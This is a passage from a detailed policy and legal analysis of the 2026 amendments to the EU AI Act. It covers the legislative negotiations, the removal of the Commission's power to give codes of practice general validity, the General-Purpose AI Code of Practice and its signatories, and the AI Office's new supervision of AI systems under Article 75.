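Two other amendments addressed the risks of advanced AI without changing the model duties. One was a recital stating that AI agents are AI systems and that their ability to act on their own can worsen risks to consumers. The other called for non-binding guidance from the AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, on AI-specific threats, including risks from "autonomous operational capabilities".

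The joint report contains none of these amendments. It does include other ideas that also appear in the legal affairs opinion, such as fixed dates for the high-risk rules, so the lead committees did not ignore it entirely.

### Copyright

The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2026) contains 29 amendments, none of which concerns Article 53. That article requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, so authors, publishers and musicians had an obvious interest in changing it. The committee adopted the opinion on 5 March by 18 votes to none, with 3 abstentions.

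A proposed recital did call for particular attention to rightholders where the Act applies to education, culture and media. Recitals help interpret a law but create no duties, and the joint report left this one out. Emma Rafowicz, the French Social Democrat who drafted the opinion, declared that she had used no input from lobbyists.

At the time, Parliament was dealing with copyright and generative AI in a separate non-legislative report, which could call for new rules but not change any. The original version called for a new copyright exception for generative AI, or a wider version of the existing exception for text and data mining. It also called for a clear machine-readable standard for opt-outs. Compromise amendments that the European Parliament (2026) drew up in January recommended swiftly clarifying how the 2019 copyright directive applies to AI training.

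This was a sensible place for the debate, because Article 53 relies on the directive for its content. Changing the EU's opt-out rules would change what a copyright policy has to cover, even if Article 53 stayed the same.

### New obligations that Parliament's lead committees wanted

The joint report would have given model providers one substantial new obligation, in Article 25 rather than in Chapter V. That article covers companies that take over responsibility for someone else's AI system, for example by changing its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider of the system has to cooperate with the new one. Amendment 37 extended this to the providers of general-purpose models inside high-risk systems. They would have had to supply:

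- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems
- information on known limitations and failure modes that could affect high-risk uses
- reasonable technical access for testing and validation

Article 53 already requires model providers to give information to companies that build on their models, but it does not mention access for testing. A firm that turns a chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants might need such access to check how the model treats different groups. Under the amendment, the original provider could avoid the obligation by clearly stating that its AI system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The amendment did not specify whether a company that supplies only the model could do the same.

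Amendment 72 would have enforced this with fines under Article 99, which national authorities largely handle. A model provider could therefore have faced these fines as well as the Commission's. The adopted law changed both Article 25 and Article 99.

The lead committees also sought to exclude providers of systemic-risk models from the lower fines for mid-sized companies. The Commission had proposed to treat mid-sized companies like small ones when setting fines. Amendment 74 would instead have put them in a separate paragraph, which contained the exclusion and did not cover fines for banned practices. The exclusion would not have affected fines for breaching Articles 53 to 55, which come under Article 101. It would have mattered only if a mid-sized provider of a systemic-risk model broke the rules for AI systems or the new duty to cooperate.

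One prominent amendment, in the committees' text, bans AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes but adds that providers may still develop the capabilities in question. It does not concern models, although Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* described it as a ban on "AI models".

The report's amendments on dates were just as limited. The committees replaced the Commission's flexible start for the high-risk rules with fixed dates in Article 113 and shortened the extra time for marking AI-generated content in Article 111. They left the provisions on models in both articles unchanged.

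### Amendments that concerned only supervision

Another group of amendments would have changed who checks model providers or the systems built on their models, and how, without changing the providers' duties.

| Provision | Author | Proposed change | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 18 | Lead committees | The AI Office keeps organised records of its communications with providers and deployers of systemic-risk models | Joint report |
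| Article 56(6) | Lead committees | The Commission also takes account of other authorities' views when it assesses codes of practice | Joint report |
| Article 56(6) | Culture committee | The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess the codes together | Opinion only |
| Article 56(6) | Legal affairs committee | The existing text stays, with the Commission's implementing power | Opinion only |
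| Article 64 | Lead committees | The AI Office receives adequate staff, money and technical resources | In the law, in substance |
| Article 75 | Lead committees | The AI Office's supervision extends to systems whose model comes from another company in the same group | In the law, in substance |
| Article 75 | Legal affairs committee | National authorities can refer signs of non-compliance or systemic risks to the AI Office, which must report back | Opinion only |

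The provision on resources may matter more to model providers than its place in the table suggests. Articles 53 to 55 require the AI Office to judge evaluations and risk assessments that some of the world's best-funded companies carry out, which it cannot do without enough specialists. The lead committees wanted staff with in-depth technical expertise to be permanently available. According to the European Parliament's summary, the adopted version requires the Commission to give the Office adequate resources to work effectively and within reasonable timeframes.

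The recital on records is weaker. The committees added no article to go with it, so it would have expressed an expectation rather than a clear obligation.

Before the plenary vote on 26 March, the ECR, the Patriots and the far-right ESN group tabled more amendments. The transport technology association ERTICO describes them as attempts to change the rules for high-risk AI, particularly for start-ups and small firms. The ECR also proposed changes on source code inspections and on recording contacts with supervisors, which again concerned enforcement. The group had voted for the joint report in committee but warned that it fell short of what Europe needs to compete (ECR Group, *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*).

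### The Council's discussions

Cyprus, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, drafted the compromise texts that the member states worked on. Governments commented in writing on the first version, and the Council circulated a second on 12 February 2026.

Stieffatre reported in *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* that the comments on the first version moved the text away from the Commission's. The Commission wanted to turn AI literacy, the duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they use, into a task for public authorities. Malta, Belgium, Spain and France insisted that the duty stay mainly with companies. Overall, Stieffatre saw the Council moving towards a stricter law than the Commission had proposed. Relief for the developers of the most capable models would have gone against that trend.

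In comments that the Council of the EU collected, Ireland supported a new ban on AI systems that enable the generation of child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate content, but Finland opposed adding any new bans to the omnibus. It argued that complicating the negotiations would push adoption closer to August 2026, and that companies needed to know well in advance what would apply to them.

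Finland's argument was about bans, but it applies at least as well to the model duties. Including them would have slowed down the law without solving an urgent problem. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warned of a related danger, that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations on the AI Act.

The Council's revised mandate of 17 April (Council of the EU, 2026) lists five political issues still open for the trilogue on 28 April. They include the new bans, Parliament's plan to move product laws out of the Act's direct scope, and the division of powers between the AI Office and national authorities. The last of these brought general-purpose models into the talks, but only as the basis of AI systems.

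### The final negotiations

In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) compared the agreement of 7 May with the institutions' earlier positions. It sorted the provisions into those that the negotiators adopted with few changes, those they altered substantially, and those that first emerged in the talks. None of the three groups includes the duties in Articles 51 to 55, the fines in Article 101 or the dates for models. The firm concluded that the deal changes the compliance calendar but "does not dismantle the AI Act's core architecture".

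Trilogues are held in private, so comparing the texts cannot rule out that negotiators discussed the model duties, but any such discussion had no effect on the law.

Article 25 is the provision in the deal that affects model providers most directly. Under the final text, as A&O Shearman describes it, providers of high-risk systems must agree in writing with their suppliers, including model suppliers, on the information and technical access the providers need to comply. The exception for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. Parliament's lead committees had adopted their own version of the duty to cooperate in March, so A&O Shearman is not quite right to list the changes to Article 25 among those that had been in no institution's position before the talks.

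The negotiated text left little room for further amendments. In a letter of 13 May, recorded in Parliament's final resolution (European Parliament, 2026), the Council committed to approving the text if Parliament adopted it. Any change in the plenary would have reopened the deal less than two months before the August deadline.

The ECR still tabled amendments, and the Patriots moved to reject the agreement. In June, Parliament voted down the Patriots' motion by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It did not vote on the ECR's amendments, because a majority had already backed the compromise text.

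## The Commission's lost power to make codes of practice generally valid

The legislators changed only one paragraph of Chapter V, Article 56(6), which concerns codes of practice. Under the original AI Act, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The amending regulation removed this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

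The change makes little difference to companies that have signed the existing code for general-purpose models. It matters more to those that refused, because they might have had to follow the code anyway if the Commission had made it generally valid.

### The old paragraph and the new one

| Task | Original Article 56(6) | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor whether participants achieve the code's objectives | AI Office and AI Board | Commission and AI Board |
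| Assess whether the code covers Articles 53 and 55 | AI Office and AI Board | Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Publish the assessment of adequacy | AI Office and AI Board | Commission |
| Approve the code and give it general validity | Commission, if it wished, by implementing act | Nobody |

Replacing the AI Office with the Commission makes no substantive difference, since the Office is part of the Commission. The role of the AI Board, which represents the member states, changes more. It used to assess codes together with the AI Office, and now it gives an opinion that the Commission must take seriously but need not follow.

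Member states also lost a vote, because the Commission would have had to submit any implementing act to a committee of their representatives, who could have blocked it by qualified majority. They have probably lost little influence in practice. The Board started work on the first code only after drafting had begun, and it mostly advised or observed.

### How the negotiators corrected the draft

The European Commission wrote the new paragraph itself, and the wording did not change during the negotiations. But the Commission's draft replaced only the first subparagraph of Article 56(6), and the power to grant general validity was in the second. Read literally, the proposal would have kept the power that, according to its explanatory memorandum, it removed.

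By 5 March 2026, the Council of the EU had fixed the Commission's faulty instruction with its third compromise text, which replaced the whole of paragraph 6. The final law does the same. Parliament's position had kept the faulty instruction and added only that the Commission should also take account of other authorities' views. The final law does not include that addition.

The Council's text also gave a new justification, which is now in recital 41. The Commission had argued only that it should set uniform conditions by implementing act where strictly necessary, without explaining why such acts were unnecessary for codes of practice.

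### The reason in recital 41

According to recital 41 of the EU's text, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so they don't strictly need approval by implementing act.

A presumption of conformity affects who has to prove what. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the authorities must presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. A provider that follows a code can use its adherence as evidence of compliance, but the Commission still judges each case.

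This accurately describes a code that the Commission has only assessed. But it is a nearly circular reason to abolish general validity, which was the one thing that might have given a code more legal effect. The change also saves companies little work, because the power was optional and the Commission had not used it for the code on general-purpose models.

The recital omits a better argument for removing the power, which is that the drafting process suits a voluntary code better than a binding one. Independent experts drafted the first code without needing the agreement of the companies, researchers and civil-society groups that took part, and they adopted some rules over participants' objections. That is acceptable when companies are free to ignore the code, but it would be harder to defend if the Commission could make the code binding on every provider without a vote in Parliament.

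### What general validity could have meant

The AI Act never defined general validity. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, uses the same term for codes of conduct. There, a data protection authority approves a code, and the Commission can then declare it generally valid.

On a narrow reading, general validity would have changed little for companies that had not signed the code. The Act attached no separate consequence to it, so a generally valid code would have remained one way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission's questions and answers on the code pointed to this reading, explaining that general validity means adherence to the code becomes a way to demonstrate compliance.

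On a much more far-reaching reading in the legal literature, a generally valid code would have become the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had not signed it. The argument is that general validity would otherwise have added nothing to a finding that the code was adequate. Such a power would have been appropriate only for a code that had been shown to work in practice, and only if no adequate alternatives had emerged.

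The wording of Article 53(4) counts against the stronger reading. It requires providers who neither adhere to an "approved" code nor comply with a European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", so companies could stay outside an approved code and comply in other ways. The old Article 56(6) provided for approval and general validity in the same sentence, which makes it hard to argue that general validity would have closed this route.

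The modest reading fits the text better, but it gives general validity almost no purpose. No court had to choose between the two readings before the Commission lost the power.

### Relying on a code that nobody can approve

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on a code of practice. Their rule for providers that use other means still refers to an "approved" code.

Even before the amendment, it was unclear what counted as approval. The old Article 56(6) used the word "approve" only for the implementing act. But in its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission considered a positive assessment by the AI Office and the Board to be enough. The amendment supports this view. According to recital 41, providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate" under Article 56(6).

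The legislators left the word "approved" in the articles instead of replacing it with "assessed as adequate". This leaves room for a weak argument, based on a very literal reading, that no approved code can exist any more and that even signatories must demonstrate alternative means of compliance. The sentences that allow providers to rely on a code do not require it to be approved, but fully answering the argument requires a recital, which is not binding.

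The recital also appears to cite the wrong article. It cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2) as the provisions that let providers rely on a code, but Article 54 is about authorised representatives, so the second reference should almost certainly be to Article 55(2). The Council's text of 5 March also cites Article 54(2).

### The power to write common rules

Although the Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity, the amending regulation left Article 56(9) unchanged. Under this paragraph, the Commission can still adopt its own common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 by implementing act if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the existing code is not adequate.

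A code was ready in time, so the Commission could now use this power only if the code is found inadequate. That could still happen, because models may develop in ways the current code does not cover well, and the new Article 56(6) requires the Commission to keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives. The threat of common rules also gives companies a reason to help write a workable code, since the Commission's version might be more burdensome.

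Common specifications are another possible route to detailed requirements. Neither these nor a harmonised standard for the model duties seems close.

### The parallel change for marking AI-generated content

Article 50(7) concerns codes on marking and labelling AI-generated content. These codes apply to AI systems rather than models. The amending regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve these codes by implementing act. The Commission can still adopt common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

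Recital 41 is therefore a little misleading when it describes the change to Article 50(7) as removing the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts, because one of those powers remains. The result is much the same as for general-purpose models, where Article 56(9) contains the fallback.

However, the test for marking codes is more demanding on paper than the test for model codes. The Commission checks whether a model code *covers* the obligations for models, but it must decide whether following a marking code is adequate to *ensure compliance* with the marking obligations.

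The negotiators changed more of the Commission's draft on the assessment of these codes. The Commission had proposed that it "may" assess them, and only for providers' duty to mark content. Parliament made the assessment compulsory. The Council extended it to deployers' duty to disclose deepfakes and certain texts, and wanted the Board to take part. The final text combines the two positions but limits the Board to giving an opinion.

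A code of this kind already exists. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, describes it as a voluntary tool that includes a set of icons for disclosing that images, audio or text are artificial.

### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The idea of using codes for general-purpose models came from France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023, while the AI Act was being negotiated, they opposed strict rules for these models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation" instead. The Act ended up with both binding duties and a voluntary code.

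The AI Office organised the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The experts published three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025, which came more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

The code has three chapters:

- Transparency covers the documentation duties and includes a form that providers can fill in.
- Copyright covers the policy that providers need for complying with EU copyright law.
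- Safety and Security covers the extra duties on systemic-risk models.

The first two are for all providers of general-purpose models. The public summary of training content is separate from the code, and the Commission's template for it applies to every provider, whether or not the provider has signed the code.

The AI Office and the Board published their positive assessments on 1 August 2025, one day before the model duties began to apply. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

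### Who has signed

The Commission announced 26 signatories that day, according to Kroet (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's list contained 21 companies that had signed the full code:

- large American developers and technology companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow
- other developers, many of them European: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER

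It is unclear why the number is lower than in 2025. The Commission notes that some signatories may not appear on the list immediately, but this would not explain companies dropping off it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. This is an odd choice under the Act. Article 56(7) allows providers *without* systemic-risk models to commit only to the parts on Article 53, but does not mention a company that wants only the part on systemic risk. The Commission accepted the signature anyway, so in practice companies can treat the chapters almost as separate codes.

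Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

### What changes for a signatory and for a company that refused

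Almost nothing changes for a signatory such as Anthropic, which can still rely on the code. The Commission has said that its enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, though signing still does not guarantee compliance with the Act. The new Article 56(6) does not require the Commission to repeat its assessment of the current code, so the amendment will matter more when the code is revised. The Commission expects to review the code at least every two years and will assess any new version itself after hearing the Board.

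Meta has the same duties under the Act as before. It has to explain to the Commission how its own measures meet them, and it can expect more requests for information than a signatory. Companies that decline to sign also miss out on the code's legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). But the Commission can no longer give general validity to the code that Meta rejected. This is a real concession to companies that refused to sign if the stronger reading of the old power was right, but under the modest reading that power would hardly have affected them.

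## Which AI systems the AI Office supervises

The amendment to Article 75(1) is the most important one for a company that makes both a general-purpose model and the products built on it. Since 27 July 2026, the AI Office alone has enforced the AI Act's rules on systems against such a company, with some exceptions. It is also the only supervisor of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities still supervise nearly all other systems.

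### How the Office became the only supervisor

The 2024 version of Article 75(1) already let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. According to a recital, supervision should take place at EU level to avoid overlaps, but the article did not rule out a national investigation of the same system.

The European Commission proposed making the Office "exclusively competent" for these systems. The Commission left out systems related to regulated products, such as medical devices, because specialised authorities already supervise those. It also wanted the Office to supervise AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the underlying model. The Commission already supervises these services under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, and wanted to enforce the DSA and the AI Act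 coherently.

The Council accepted the principle but changed its scope. By February 2026, its second draft also covered cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same undertaking. In comments the Council collected from 21 governments, Poland pointed out that the original wording let a company avoid the AI Office by putting its models and systems into separate subsidiaries.

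The second draft also exempted critical infrastructure. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described it as placing a few more restrictions on the Commission. Several governments still wanted further restrictions. Germany objected to displacing established supervisors, particularly in finance, while the Netherlands and Austria wanted to keep national supervision of AI in policing, migration and the courts.

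The third draft, of 5 March, largely met these requests. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), a note from the presidency, explains that the draft extended the exceptions to cover law enforcement, border management and judicial authorities, and financial institutions. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reported that the Council's negotiating position kept these exceptions.

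Parliament also wanted to include companies in the same undertaking, according to *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a post on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy. Both institutions added exceptions, but these differed, so the negotiators still had to settle the exact division of powers.

### Same provider or same undertaking

Under the final wording in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office supervises a system based on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both, or if the two providers belong to the same undertaking. If an American parent company trains a model and its Irish subsidiary provides a chatbot based on it, the AI Office therefore supervises the chatbot.

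The adopted rule applies whether or not the model poses systemic risk. Germany had supported AI Office supervision for companies with systemic-risk models, but the rule also covers a small developer whose product uses its own, much less capable general-purpose model.

The amending regulation does not define "undertaking". Czechia had objected that the AI Act's article on fines uses the same word for a single offender, and Italy suggested that "group" might be clearer. In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can consist of several companies under common control. This meaning fits recital 31, which refers to several providers within one undertaking. Under it, a wholly owned subsidiary clearly belongs to the same undertaking as its parent, but the status of a joint venture or a company with a large minority shareholder is less obvious.

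### What stays with national authorities

Some systems remain under national supervision even if their provider also made the model.

| Exception | Where it first appeared | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systems related to regulated products (Annex I) | Commission's proposal | AI in robot-assisted surgery |
| Critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2) | Council draft, by February 2026 | A safety component in the electricity supply |
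| Systems provided by law enforcement or border authorities | Council draft of March 2026 | A police force's own tool for assessing evidence |
| Systems provided by financial institutions | Council draft of March 2026 | A bank's own credit-scoring system |
| Administration of justice (part of Annex III, point 8) | Council draft of March 2026 | A tool that helps judges research the law |

The exceptions for the police, border authorities and banks cover only systems that these bodies *provide*. If a police force buys an evidence tool from a company that built the tool on its own model, the AI Office supervises that company. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the exception more broadly than the law does, as covering systems that these authorities *use*. The exception for justice, however, depends on how a system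 is used, so a research tool for judges stays under national supervision whoever makes it.

The exception for the police also has a drafting problem. It covers systems from law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but that provision concerns only financial institutions. Read literally, the condition would remove almost all of the exception for the police and border authorities. The sensible reading, which AKOS also adopts, is that the condition applies only to financial institutions.

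The condition matters for banks because Article 74(6) concerns high-risk systems used in financial services, which include credit scoring but not ordinary customer chatbots. If a bank trained its own general-purpose model and used it for both, which is unlikely, the financial supervisor would check the credit scoring and the AI Office would check the chatbot.

The Netherlands got only some of the exceptions it wanted. It had also asked for national authorities to keep their powers over systems that assess claims for public benefits and over all systems in point 8 of Annex III, which includes AI intended to influence elections. Those systems come under the AI Office if their provider also made the model.

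### The companies that use the system

The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. An insurance company that uses ChatGPT to answer customers therefore remains under national supervision for its own duties, while the AI Office supervises OpenAI. If OpenAI uses ChatGPT in its own customer service, the AI Office supervises that use too.

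The Netherlands wanted national authorities to supervise all deployers, and the AI Office to supervise only the providers' obligations. It feared that the Office might otherwise investigate ministries, police forces or courts that used such systems. Sweden supported the Council's wording, under which the Office would also supervise deployers that belong to the same undertaking as the provider. The adopted limit should remove most of the Dutch concern, because a ministry that buys a chatbot is not part of the provider's undertaking.

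The division may still complicate an investigation. If an employer's chatbot treats applicants unfairly, the cause could lie in the system or in the employer's instructions. The national authority can examine the employer, but it must leave the provider to the AI Office.

### Systems in very large platforms and search engines

The DSA places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission designates them as very large. The first designations, in April 2023, included the platforms Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (then called Twitter), and the search engines Google Search and Bing.

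Article 75(1) also covers AI systems that are integrated into, or constitute, a very large online platform or search engine. This applies whoever developed the underlying model, and even if the system does not use a general-purpose model. For example, it covers an AI system that can only select videos for each user of a very large platform.

The exceptions for police, banks and other sensitive areas do not apply to systems in these services, because they are exceptions only to the rule on general-purpose models. For example, if a platform integrated a bank's credit-scoring system, the AI Office would supervise the bank as the system's provider. If the bank offered the same system on its own website, a financial supervisor would be responsible.

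Recital 32 of the EU's text makes the Digital Services Act (DSA) the "first point of entry" for assessing these systems. The DSA already requires a very large platform to assess the risks of its service, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The Commission's DSA staff examine this material first, and may ask the AI Office about a parallel assessment under the AI Act or about whether one of the Act's bans applies. The Office can still investigate and penalise infringements afterwards. This order appears only in the recital, so it is better read as guidance for the Commission than as a condition for opening an investigation.

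The recital also says that the Commission can use information from a procedure under one of the two laws in a procedure under the other only if the company agrees. A company under investigation has little reason to agree, which somewhat weakens the argument from coherence. The authorities must also take earlier fines for the same conduct into account, so that the total remains proportionate.

### Four products and their supervisors

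The rules give these results for four common kinds of product:

| System | Supervisor of its provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, a chatbot from the model's own developer | AI Office | OpenAI develops both the chatbot and its models |
| A start-up's hiring tool that runs on an OpenAI model | National authority | The start-up and OpenAI are separate undertakings |
| Grok, an assistant inside the social network X | AI Office | xAI develops both Grok and its models, and X is a very large platform |
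| Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, when it runs on an OpenAI model | National authority | Microsoft and OpenAI are partners, but a partnership alone does not make them one undertaking |

If the start-up trained its own general-purpose model and used that instead of OpenAI's, its supervisor would change. The supervisor might also change if the start-up fine-tuned OpenAI's model so heavily that it became the provider of a new one. The tool would still do the same job for the same employers, and the start-up would have the same high-risk duties, most of which apply only from December 2027.

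While the tool runs on OpenAI's model, the national authority may need information that the start-up does not have. The older Article 75(3) still lets an authority ask the AI Office for information about the model that it cannot get otherwise. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This helps with a particular investigation, but it does not let the authority supervise OpenAI's model.

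Grok meets both tests for supervision by the AI Office because xAI and X have belonged to the same group since 2025. If X instead integrated an unrelated company's assistant, the AI Office would supervise that company as the provider, and X might remain under national supervision as a deployer. If X offered the assistant under its own name, it would probably count as a provider and come under the AI Office too.

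The AI Office's "exclusive" supervision applies only to the AI Act. Paul, Weiss (2026), a law firm, notes that the Commission, Ireland's data protection authority and two British regulators all opened formal investigations over AI-generated sexualised images such as Grok's. The amending regulation leaves data protection cases with the Irish authority. The AI Act's ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes has applied since 2 December 2026, and the AI Office is now responsible for enforcing it against xAI.

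Copilot is the hardest of the four cases. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, but an investment normally creates a single undertaking only if it brings control. The AI Office would become Copilot's supervisor if Microsoft switched it to one of Microsoft's own models, or if Microsoft integrated it into Bing, whatever model it used. Article 75 does not address an assistant that sends some requests to Microsoft's model and others to a partner's. Dividing the supervision of such a product by request would be impractical, so the Commission may have to explain how it reads the rule.

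### The case for central supervision

The best argument for central supervision is that one authority can examine a chatbot together with its model. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, the AI Office can look at both the model's evaluations and the chatbot's filters, whereas a national authority would have direct powers only over the chatbot. Recital 31 gives greater coherence, clarity and effectiveness as the reasons for extending the AI Office's role to systems.

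Central supervision also saves work if the AI Office has enough specialists. A company that offers its assistant in 27 countries deals with one authority under the AI Act, and the member states do not each need specialists who can examine the assistant. Germany acknowledged that the change could reduce the burden on national authorities, and Poland saw technical and organisational advantages.

These arguments are convincing for general chatbots but less so for a hiring tool, because many of the questions it raises concern employment practices and the treatment of applicants rather than the model. Germany complained that Article 75 would assign supervision according to who developed the model, regardless of the system's risk. The comparison between the start-up's tool and an identical one from a model developer supports this complaint, which the final law did not resolve.

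### The objections from member states

Stieffatre described 226 pages of comments on the Council's first draft as a sign that governments increasingly wanted to regain control over sensitive points. In later comments on Article 75, governments objected for several different reasons.

Some governments feared that the AI Office's remit would keep growing. Poland expected this if a few large companies came to dominate the market for models. The Netherlands expected it because it thought general-purpose models would become easier for small organisations to develop. Both could be right, because the remit depends on how many makers of AI systems also make their own models. The adopted law sets no limit based on size or risk, so the AI Office could eventually supervise many small companies whose products raise no unusual questions.

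Estonia questioned whether the AI Office's exclusive competence respected subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. It wanted to limit the Office to cases with a cross-border aspect, but the legislators did not adopt this limit. The limit would probably have made little difference for the best-known chatbots, which are available across the EU, but it could have left national authorities to supervise local products from small developers.

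Ireland was more concerned about online platforms and wanted the AI Office to act on them only where the authority in the company's home country had not acted on the same infringement. It also urged caution about giving the Commission more powers before anyone had assessed how well the division of tasks under the DSA was working. The final law includes neither request, and recital 32 relies instead on coordination between the authorities.

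Austria raised the most fundamental objection, which concerned the AI Office's independence. It argued that the Office, as part of a Commission with political tasks, should not supervise AI used by law enforcement, migration authorities or the courts, because supervision gives insight into those authorities' internal processes and data. Austria wanted the Office to meet the same legal requirements as national authorities, including those on independence.

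The legislators responded by adding exceptions for systems that police and border authorities provide themselves and for tools for the administration of justice. They did not make the AI Office more independent, as the new Articles 75 to 75d do not require it to meet the independence rules for national authorities. Austria also failed to keep enforcement of the AI Act's bans at national level, as the Grok case illustrates.

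Another safeguard applies when an investigation involves access to a public authority's data or system. Under Article 75(1c), the relevant market surveillance authority must now assist the AI Office in such cases. Poland had asked for these investigations to take place in cooperation with national authorities, warning that the Commission might gain access to large amounts of personal data held by public institutions. The article does not allow the market surveillance authority to refuse access.

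Sweden wanted national authorities to be able to refuse requests for assistance that would seriously disrupt their own work. Article 75(1b) requires them to cooperate and gives them no such right, although it limits their powers to what is necessary and leaves national procedures in place.

### Data protection and certification

In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) called for the articles of the law to define the AI Office's role clearly (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies also wanted to avoid any overlap with the EDPS's independent oversight of AI systems that EU institutions develop or use.

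The legislators met the request only in part. They listed the exceptions for national authorities in Article 75(1) but left the one for EU institutions in recital 31, as the Commission had proposed. Article 74(9) already makes the European Data Protection Supervisor responsible for these institutions, so a conflict is unlikely. Including the exception in Article 75(1) would still have been clearer.

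The proposal would have allowed the Commission itself to assess high-risk systems before their release and then supervise them. Spain warned that this could significantly undermine the Commission's independence as a supervisor. Under the final Article 75(1e), the Commission is still responsible for these assessments but must entrust them to notified bodies, the organisations that certify products under EU law.

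This largely keeps the Commission from checking its own assessment, although the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider pays the body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task if the body does not do it adequately. Few companies are likely to need the procedure, because products under Annex I are outside the AI Office's remit for general-purpose models, and among the uses in Annex III only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently involve third-party assessment.

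### What the AI Office must tell national authorities

Under Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems in the AI Office's remit report serious incidents to the Office instead of to a national authority. The Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country of the provider or its legal representative.

Portugal had asked how this would work when an incident in one member state needed a national response. The final text does not fully answer the question. If a system from a provider in Ireland causes serious harm in Portugal, the Irish authority is the only one that paragraph 1a expressly requires the AI Office to inform. The paragraph does not prevent the AI Office from also informing the Portuguese authority, which would make sense.

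Under Article 75(1d), the AI Office must notify the national authority before banning, withdrawing or recalling an AI system in a country where it is on sale. The Office must also consult other authorities "where appropriate". The Council's second draft had only allowed the Office to consult them, and Austria had asked for an obligation.

### How a national authority can ask the AI Office to act

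The Netherlands pointed out that if the AI Office had exclusive supervision, national authorities could not act on a suspected infringement that the Office decided not to pursue. Slovakia wanted national authorities to be able to raise concerns on their own initiative. The final law provides a procedure for this in Article 75(2a), similar to the one Parliament's legal affairs committee had proposed.

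Suppose the Dutch authority suspects that a chatbot breaks the AI Act, and the chatbot's developer also made the model. The authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion. It sends a request through the Netherlands' single point of contact. The request names the company and sets out the facts, the provisions at issue and the authority's reasons. It can also describe the harm.

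The AI Office must take the "utmost account" of the request. It must reply without undue delay, and within four months of receiving the request at the latest, either stating that it intends to use its powers or explaining why it will not. If it takes up the case, it must report major developments and the outcome.

The four-month limit applies only to deciding whether to act, and there is no deadline for finishing an investigation. The Office can act sooner, which matters if a chatbot is causing harm every day. It can also start a case on its own initiative or after a complaint, without waiting for a national authority.

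If the AI Office declines, the Dutch authority receives reasons but still cannot open its own case against the provider under the AI Act. The gap the Netherlands described therefore remains, although the AI Office now breaches the law if it ignores a request. The article sets no consequence if the Office misses the deadline.

The procedure also contains a small drafting error. It requires the national authority to assist the AI Office "in accordance with paragraph 1a", but that paragraph is about incident reports, and the duty to assist is in paragraph 1b. The Council's second draft had that duty in paragraph 1a, so the legislators probably forgot to update the reference when they renumbered the text.

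## The AI Office's powers over systems compared with its powers over models

When the AI Office investigates a chatbot, it can search the company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties. It has neither power when it investigates the model behind the chatbot, because the two sets of powers come from different negotiations. Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act, which cover models, date from 2024, and the amending regulation did not change them. Articles 75a to 75d, which cover the systems that the Office alone supervises, are new.

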